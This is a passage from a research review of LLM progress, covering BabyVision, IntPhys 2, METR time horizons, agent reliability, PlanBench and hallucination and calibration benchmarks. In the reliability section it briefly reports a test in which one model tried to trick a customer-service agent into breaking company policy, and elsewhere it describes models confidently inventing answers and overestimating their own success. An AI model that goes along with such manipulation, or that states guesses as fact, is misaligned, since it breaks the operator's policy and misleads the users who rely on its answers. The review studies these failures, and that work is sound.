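Reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters answered 14.6%, 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2% of the questions correctly. The dip at 8 billion is well within sampling error. The 9-point difference between 8 and 235 billion is more than three standard errors, so size did help. But the largest model, about 30 times the size of the 8 billion one, still got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. Chen and colleagues suggest that catching up with people may need changes in design or training.

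Results varied widely between tasks. Most models scored at or near zero on tracing curves through intersections, but GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.3%. Every model had difficulty counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. The best scored 20.5%, while people made no mistakes.

LLM Stats lists a later BabyVision score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot reported this score itself. Developers sometimes let a model crop or measure images with software, and if Moonshot did so, the score would be hard to compare with the original ones. Newer models may have done better. Despite this uncertainty, models score below people on BabyVision but are improving, which adds to the rise in spatial reasoning that Khoja and Hiscott found on SPACE. They report a similar rise on MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, from 38.8% for GPT-4o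 to 59.7% for GPT-5.

### What models take from video

Learning from video, one of Bouchard's six problems, can mean training a model on video so that it learns how the world behaves, or showing a trained model a video and asking about it. Nearly all published tests of LLMs are of the second kind.

An LLM usually receives a video as a series of still frames, often one per second, each converted to tokens. Qwen3-VL fits 30 minutes of video into 256,000 tokens, or about 142 tokens per second. A cup that falls off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so at one frame per second the model may get one frame of the cup on the table and the next of it in pieces. One frame per second is enough for many common tests, which ask what happens in a film, who does what, or when an inserted frame appears, but it can leave out the frames needed to answer a question about motion.

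Kairui Hu, Penghao Wu and colleagues tried to measure learning more directly in *Video-MMMU* (2025), using 300 lecture videos. They gave people and models exam questions before and after watching, and calculated

(score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

Someone whose score rises from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. By this measure, people gained 33.1% and GPT-4o gained 15.6%. On the whole benchmark, which also asks what the lectures contain, people scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 61.2%. OpenAI reports 84.6% for GPT-5. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 refutes the claim of zero progress for questions about lecture videos. But a model that already knows the subject can score well without learning much from the lecture, and developers usually publish the overall score instead of the gain.

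### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Babies tend to look longer at these than at ordinary events. Florian Bordes, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta adapted the method to test AI models in *IntPhys 2* (2025). Their computer-generated videos show objects that either behave normally or break basic physical rules, for instance by disappearing, changing shape or passing through one another. A model must judge which events are possible, and guessing would score 50%. People scored nearly perfectly. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott described the best models as only slightly better than chance.

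This looks like the closest thing to zero in vision, but the result comes from a single point in time, and no later scores are known. It is also consistent with o1's 75% on intuitive physics in the study of core knowledge, because a model can often answer a question about a picture of a ramp from what it has read about ramps, but no text describes where a particular ball should reappear from behind a particular wall.

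Models trained to predict video have done better on an earlier version of the test. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned by filling in hidden parts of videos in an abstract form instead of pixel by pixel. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Nicolas Ballas and colleagues report that it picked out the impossible event 98% of the time on the original IntPhys, while LLMs that accept video input scored close to chance. Even a version trained on a week of video beat chance.

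The result supports LeCun's approach, but V-JEPA contains no language model, so this isn't progress by LLMs. The comparison is also a little unfair to LLMs, because the researchers measured V-JEPA's surprise directly, as the error in its predictions, whereas LLMs had to put their judgements into words. The experiments with circles and crossing lines found information inside models that didn't appear in their answers, and the same could be true of information about physics.

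The line between the two kinds of model is less clear when developers join them. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues connected their video model to a language model. The combination got 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about short videos, which they describe as the best result for models of about 8 billion parameters. LLMs that take images already include a separately trained vision encoder, so it would be arbitrary to exclude this one because its encoder learned from video. Its gains therefore count as progress in LLMs' scores. A sceptic who says LLMs lack the right mechanism could still reply that the video encoder supplied it.

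Video generators are weaker evidence for either side. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues had several generators continue films of real physical experiments. They found that how realistic a video looked was unrelated to how well it followed physics, so Ben West's bet on more realistic videos would not have tested the generators' understanding of physics.

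Whether LLMs learn physics from video during training is a separate and largely unanswered question. Google says it trains its Gemini models on video as well as text, but no frontier developer is known to have published what the video contributed. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, add video for only one, and compare them on IntPhys 2 and the hidden-ball test. If the video made no difference at several scales, the claim of no progress would be much better supported than it is now.

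## Long tasks and reliability

Writing a large program or finishing a long game takes hundreds of steps, and a model has to keep working towards the same goal even when some of them go wrong. Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* in March 2025 that LLMs "still seem as terrible at this as they'd been in the GPT-3 ...", when ChatGPT first came out in 2022. Coding agents broke down once the code became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. On this view, newer models last a little longer because they have memorised more problem-solving templates, but they still lose track when a task goes beyond those templates.

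Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He agreed that staying on course over long tasks was the key ability, but thought models had probably been improving at it for several years. In an earlier argument between the two, Ruthenis had estimated that models made about zero progress from GPT-3 to o1 on a hard-to-define quality behind both innovation and reliability. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine that GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person on this quality, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Each model would be a large improvement on the one before, yet someone waiting for a useful innovation would have seen none from any of them. This is another floor effect, except that progress is judged by a person's impressions instead of a test.

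Another commenter divided long tasks into two kinds. In the first, an employer could replace Alice halfway through with Bob, a capable stranger, who would need only a short look at her notes. In the second, Alice has spent weeks learning how the parts of a particular company or program fit together, and none of this knowledge is on the internet. The commenter expected LLMs to learn to do the first kind but to keep struggling with the second. Ruthenis doubted that many real jobs were of the first kind.

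Kokotajlo bet Cole Wyeth, the sceptic who later revised a published model of how LLMs work, that METR's 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2027. Wyeth suspected that much of the recent progress came from overfitting to benchmarks, and that this would become apparent in METR's measurements before they reached eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Wyeth conceded, said the score surprised him, and now considers very short timelines to advanced AI more likely than not.

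The 12-hour result counts against Wyeth's prediction, but not against every sceptic's. One of the sceptics who think scores will rise until data and computing power run out expected models to pass eight hours by 2027, perhaps much sooner, but guessed that they would stall before tasks that take a person a month.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software and research, and timed skilled people doing them. The shortest take a few seconds. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein gives the example of choosing which of several files probably contains a password from their names alone. GPT-2, from 2019, could already do this. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations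 to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours.

Each model then attempts the tasks, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. A task of length h gives σ(0), which is 50%. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, at about 48 minutes.

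A horizon of 4 hours is a measure of difficulty, on tasks of the kind METR chose. It doesn't mean that the model works for 4 hours, since it may finish in ten minutes, or that it can do anything a person can do in 4 hours.

### From minutes to more than a working day

The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a table published in January 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
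|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. METR's first paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about three to four months. Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated the growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that the software engineering forecasts they had made for 2026 on 14 January already seemed much too conservative a month later.

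No plausible error could turn a 200-fold increase into zero, but the individual figures are imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. If a model succeeds at half of 14 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate extends about 26 percentage points either way. Fitting the curve to shorter and longer tasks as well reduces this uncertainty, but the estimated horizon still depends heavily on the few tasks near the point where the curve crosses 50%. A developer who happened to train a model on similar problems could raise its horizon noticeably.

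The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) reported that August. The January table gives the same model 3 hours 34 minutes because METR had changed its set of tasks. In March 2026, METR published Alexander Barry's analysis of how modelling choices affect the estimates, and a correction that month lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

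METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In a hypothetical set, the longest tasks are ten that take people 16 hours, and these alone fix the position of the curve, with β at 0.6. A model that solves six of them has a horizon of about 26 hours, one that solves seven has a horizon of 43, and one that solves eight has a horizon of 79. Two more successes, which could be luck, would triple the horizon. These horizons are also longer than any task in the set, so they depend on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape there. Longer tasks would solve this, but METR would have to pay specialists for days of work to time each one.

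The Mythos Preview figure of at least 16 hours is still the latest reliable one. METR published a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but described it as not robust, and there is no known METR measurement for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Because the Mythos Preview figure is a lower limit from the spring, it can't show whether growth has slowed since then.

### What clean tasks leave out

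Ruthenis objected that the tasks in METR's benchmark were unrealistically clean. They come with clear instructions and an environment that leaves little room for error, so the easiest thing to do is solve the problem properly. The people METR timed were also skilled newcomers to each problem, much like Bob. A long horizon is therefore better evidence about work that a capable stranger could take over than about work that depends on knowledge like Alice's.

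METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested part of this objection by giving 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Some of the agent's solutions passed the automatic tests. Researchers reviewed four of these by hand, and none was good enough to use without changes. The usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and messy code.

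A score based only on automatic tests would therefore have made the agent look more useful than it was. But four solutions is a small sample. If 35% of the agent's passing solutions were acceptable, there would be an 18% chance (0.65⁴) of finding none in four. METR later asked maintainers to judge a larger collection, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), and they would have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed. The tasks and models differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure improvement, but the later one shows that the acceptance rate isn't always close to zero.

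How long a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. METR notes that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although more expensive jobs should usually take people longer. The METR researcher who raised this did not know why. Time horizons can also be far shorter outside software. In the same note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

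### Why small gains in each step matter

Part of the steep growth in horizons may be a matter of arithmetic, as in the earlier example of ten-step tasks. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
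|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable task ten times as long. On a test of 100 single steps, the same improvement would reduce the expected number of mistakes from 1 to 0.1, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Scores on a test of short questions could therefore level off near the maximum while models became able to do much longer tasks. Conversely, a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can manage may come from a modest change in the underlying ability.

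The formula assumes that steps are independent, and they often aren't. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues, who use it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), tested the assumption with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which numbers to look up and add to a running total. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps.

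METR's data also fit the simple formula poorly. If steps were independent and equally difficult, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the longest 50% horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes, while the best 80% horizon was about 26 minutes, or 19% of that. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model fails at some short ones and succeeds at some long ones. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that catches nine out of ten gets much further than its raw error rate would suggest, and learning to do this may account for some of the growth in horizons.

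### More accurate, but hardly more consistent

Many uses require a success rate above 50%. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% chance of completing a six-hour task essentially useless, because anyone who chains three such tasks will usually fail. The chance of completing all three is 12.5%. At 80% per task, it is 51%, which most employers still would not call reliable.

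The 80% horizon has also risen steeply. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months, which would multiply it about sevenfold in a year. This is weaker evidence of growing reliability than it seems, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve. If the curve moves towards longer tasks without becoming steeper, both horizons rise by the same proportion.

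An average over many tasks also can't show how reliably a model does any one of them. Imagine two assistants that are given the same 100 jobs every day and complete 80 on average. One always fails at the same 20, so its manager can learn to give those to someone else. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing at any job, so its manager has to check everything.

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, measured such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They divided reliability into four parts:

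- Consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task again.
- Robustness, or whether it copes with small disturbances, such as a reworded request or a faulty tool.
- Predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety, or how much harm its failures do.

One study tested 14 models, released over about a year and a half, on web research and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially across those releases, but reliability improved only a little.

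Consistency improved the least. According to Kirgis, who worked on the study, it measured whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes the same path, and uses similar resources. Consistency of results improved, but more slowly than accuracy, and the other two hardly changed. On GAIA, the web research benchmark, more accurate models were no more consistent overall than less accurate ones (a line fitted to overall consistency against accuracy had a slope of −0.03).

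This is one of the better-supported flat results for LLMs, since it covers several developers and both older and newer models. But some of it may not be bad news. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time has an inconsistent path but may be perfectly dependable. By a simple measure, consistency of results can also fall as a model improves. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two attempts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 5% that is 90.5%, because both attempts nearly always fail, while at p = 50% it is only 50%. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models only on tasks that each usually gets right, where users would notice a lapse.

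Other parts of reliability have clearly changed. Older models were overconfident at every level of stated confidence, whereas GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models tend to be underconfident. In a separate customer service simulation that Kirgis ran, another model tried to trick the assistant into breaking company policy. The tricks worked easily on the previous generation but never on the four newest models. This is a large improvement in one form of robustness, but it doesn't show that the models are safe from manipulation, because people would try different tricks.

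Models still have some weaknesses that matter on long tasks. OpenAI's own figures, quoted by Kirgis, show that GPT-5.4 finds specified passages 97.3% of the time in a short text but only 36.6% of the time in a text of about half a million to a million tokens. An agent using such a model could miss its original instructions even when they are still in the context window. The latest Claude models did much better.

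### Longer horizons and real research

If models can do 12-hour tasks, they should be increasingly useful in research at the companies that build them. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, doubts that the evidence shows this. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interpreted an OpenAI chart as showing that models' performance on real research tasks stayed flat at about 15 minutes from January to July 2026. By February, models' horizons on METR's tasks were about 50 times as long.

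Both can be right, since research inside a company depends heavily on knowledge like Alice's. The line would also stay flat if researchers gave better models harder work. Testing the January and July models on the same tasks under the same conditions would show which explanation is right. Naam's reading also covers only six months at one company, so it is a reason to doubt that METR's trend carries over to real research, but not evidence that models had stopped improving at such research.

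Another OpenAI test is probably too hard to reveal much. It consists of research and engineering problems that each delayed a real project by more than a day. Kirgis reports that the best model had solved 8.33% of them by March 2026. Kirgis adds that the questions are private and that OpenAI has an incentive to start from a low baseline.

Agents did better in an experiment that Kirgis describes, where they had ten hours, one graphics chip and a measurable goal. They had to improve small open models' benchmark scores through further training. The starting models averaged 7.5%, and Opus 4.6 raised this to 23.2%. The original developers' own versions, made with far more resources, averaged 51.1%. Earlier agents would often have got stuck long before ten hours, which is the failure Ruthenis described. Opus 4.6 kept making useful progress, though on a task whose results it could easily check.

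### Planning with blocks

Long tasks mix planning with many other skills. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests planning more directly. In its best-known problems, the model has to plan how to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. A program can check whether the plan works, so a convincing explanation doesn't affect the score.

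GPT-4 solved about 35% of these problems, but almost none when the researchers disguised them by giving the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The logic was identical, so the drop suggested that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved about 24%.

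These results show progress in planning when the possible actions are known in advance. They don't measure hierarchical planning, which is the ability on Bouchard's list. The block problems list every permitted move, whereas a person making a sandwich has to decide what the subtasks are and how far to break each one down. METR's longer tasks require some of this, since nobody gives the agent a list of steps, but the scores don't separate planning from programming skill.

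By 2025, GPT-5 could solve about as many problems from a harder set as LAMA, a well-established planning program that searches systematically for a solution. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared LAMA with GPT-5 and two other LLMs in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. When they replaced the meaningful names in the problems with arbitrary ones, which makes no difference to LAMA, all three LLMs solved fewer, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models.

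## False statements and knowing what one does not know

An LLM that has no answer often makes one up, whereas a planning program such as LAMA returns nothing if it fails to find a valid plan. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Newer models clearly produce fewer of them, but for a while this was only because they knew more, not because they had become better at admitting ignorance.

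### Three measures on 100 questions

Suppose an older and a newer model each get the same 100 factual questions and may decline to answer.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 48 | 32 |
| Declined | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In this example, the newer model makes a third fewer false statements, but its hallucination rate is the same as the older model's.

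Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence for each of 50 answers, about 40 of them should be right. If only 30 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones, for example if it gives 65% confidence for every answer and gets 65% of them right.

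### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. They compare producing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ,

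where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, V/E is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A network that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore often state false ones.

How often a network gets facts wrong depends on how many facts its training data mention only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species they saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species they haven't seen yet.

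This limit applies only to a model that has only been pretrained. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Some errors also have a different cause, and reasoning can correct them. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

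The second stage is later training, where developers could teach models to admit ignorance. Most tests discourage this. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90% a mistake costs 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and declining would be better. (For a threshold of 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3. The paper's figure of 2 appears to be a slip.)

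The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring makes actual models guess. Developers all face much the same benchmarks, but in November 2025 some models guessed on about a quarter of the questions they couldn't answer and others on more than 80%. Some developers may care less about benchmark scores, but in that case the benchmarks are only part of the explanation.

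The theory's treatment of truth is also a problem. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, any statement a model trained on Wikipedia produces that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2025 version counts only falsehoods as errors, but assumes that the training data contain none. It therefore explains little about models that repeat popular myths, although its authors expect real error rates to be higher because real training data do contain falsehoods.

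### What search adds

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, and its pass mark is part of the reason GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored the same on memory retrieval. Results on SimpleQA also show how much a model can gain just by declining to answer. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right, got 61% wrong and declined to answer 1%. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA.

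| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but it gave about two-thirds fewer false answers. If it had started with o4-mini's accuracy and declined half the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. It must therefore have been fairly good at distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

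Search raises the scores far more. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini that could search the web got 90% and 88% of SimpleQA right, compared with 38% and 9% without search. Most of the improvement that users of such products see on questions like these may therefore come from the search engine. Search also nearly eliminated the difference between the large model and the small one. It doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody has put online, and the higher scores don't show whether a model recognises when it doesn't know something.

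### A year of Omniscience scores

Testing a model without search can show what the model itself contributes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The models have no tools, and the prompt states that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. The main score, or index, is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

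When a model's hallucination rate hasn't been published, it can be calculated from the model's accuracy and index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20. The model therefore answered 57 − 20 = 37 questions in 100 wrongly. Since it didn't get 43 right, its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%. The table includes both published rates and rates calculated this way.

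| Model | Tested by | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 88% | about 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5 |

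For several months, the big developers' new models answered more factual questions correctly but were no more likely to say so when they didn't have the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model beat the previous best accuracy by 14 points. But according to Aigazine, its hallucination rate was about 88%, the same as for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's rate rose by 5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, too much to be chance with this many questions. The rate for Anthropic's leading models rose by about 24 points over the year, though the newer one still gave fewer wrong answers in total.

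This isn't quite a fair test of whether models have become worse at recognising their own ignorance. Each model's rate is based on the questions it missed, and a model with 67% accuracy misses mostly obscure ones. It might have just enough information about these to produce a plausible wrong answer. Comparing Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1 only on questions that both missed would remove the difference in questions.

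The hallucination rate then fell steeply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best index, 44. It was not among the three models with the highest accuracy, so its accuracy was at most 65% and its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%. Two months later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a hallucination rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In a year, Google's models had gone from about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions to about 5, with somewhat higher accuracy and no search.

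Artificial Analysis's change to the questions in October is unlikely to explain the drop, because it removed questions that had become too easy, and the hallucination rate excludes questions a model gets right. Memorising the published questions does not explain it either, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. Google could still have trained its models to decline questions in this style, and they might make up answers more often in ordinary conversation.

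A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4% in November, but its accuracy was no more than about 48%, judging by its absence from the top three on the index. Carbon's result is more impressive because the model gave many right answers and few wrong ones.

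The timing fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation. They had asked for penalties in mainstream tests, not just in specialised hallucination tests, and by September 2026 Omniscience counted towards Artificial Analysis' widely quoted overall index. Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to their 50% threshold. But no developer is known to have given this as the reason its models changed, and GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 kept guessing even though the penalty had been in place for months.

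### Calibration on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. For each question, the model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and take the root mean square of the gaps. For two groups of equal size with gaps of 10 and 50 points, the calibration error is √((10² + 50²)/2) ≈ 36 points.

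The leading models' errors have fallen since early 2025, when they were typically above 80 points. Part of the fall comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error of 100 minus its accuracy, so its error falls as its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence never drops. The last column gives 100 minus accuracy for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
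|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Best calibrated in August 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Best calibrated in November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |

The figures for the best-calibrated models come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard and its later version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the figures for Gemini, GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.7 as of May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but it is nearly as high as it would be if the model had claimed certainty every time. The improvement came mostly from more correct answers and hardly at all from expressing doubt. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the lowest error on the leaderboard fell from 34 points to 20. As a share of the error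 that constant certainty would produce, it fell only from 43% to 37%. Some models have clearly learned to express doubt, but the best of them could already do it fairly well in 2025.

The test also exaggerates overconfidence. It includes only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions where those models were confidently wrong. This selection affects later models less, so they may look better calibrated partly for that reason. Errors in the answer key may also exaggerate overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

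The question set may also explain why this result differs from the study of agents, where GPT-5.4 tended to be underconfident. People are often overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A model could likewise be overconfident on an exam designed to make models fail and underconfident at web research, even if its self-knowledge were the same in both cases.

Calibration, a form of self-knowledge, can get worse during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

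### Predicting their own success

Before starting a job, an agent would benefit from knowing whether it can finish. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a test of Llama, GPT and Claude models, all without extended reasoning, on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success at a task and later attempted it separately.

Every model overestimated its own success. Overconfidence decreased from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. The researchers also measured how well the models distinguished tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Again only the Claude models improved, although most of them remained below several of the Llama and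 GPT models. In two of the three families, stronger models were therefore no more accurate at assessing themselves. The models were ordered by ability, which is not quite the same as order of release, and the comparison excludes the reasoning models that people now use for most programming.

*Blind Spots* (2026) included harder tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. Stronger models again appear to judge themselves better, but a model that succeeds more often has less room to overestimate its success rate.

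Asking a model for a general opinion of its skill works less well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), researchers described prediction tasks to models and asked them to rate how well they would do at each. These ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. The models' answers to the tasks revealed much more about their performance, though researchers often had to process the answers to extract this information. A model's behaviour can evidently reveal things about its ability that it doesn't report when asked.

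### Reporting internal states

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour using more than general knowledge of LLMs. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained GPT-4o on records of Llama's answers. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama seemed to have access to information about itself that was not in the records. The method worked only on simple tasks.

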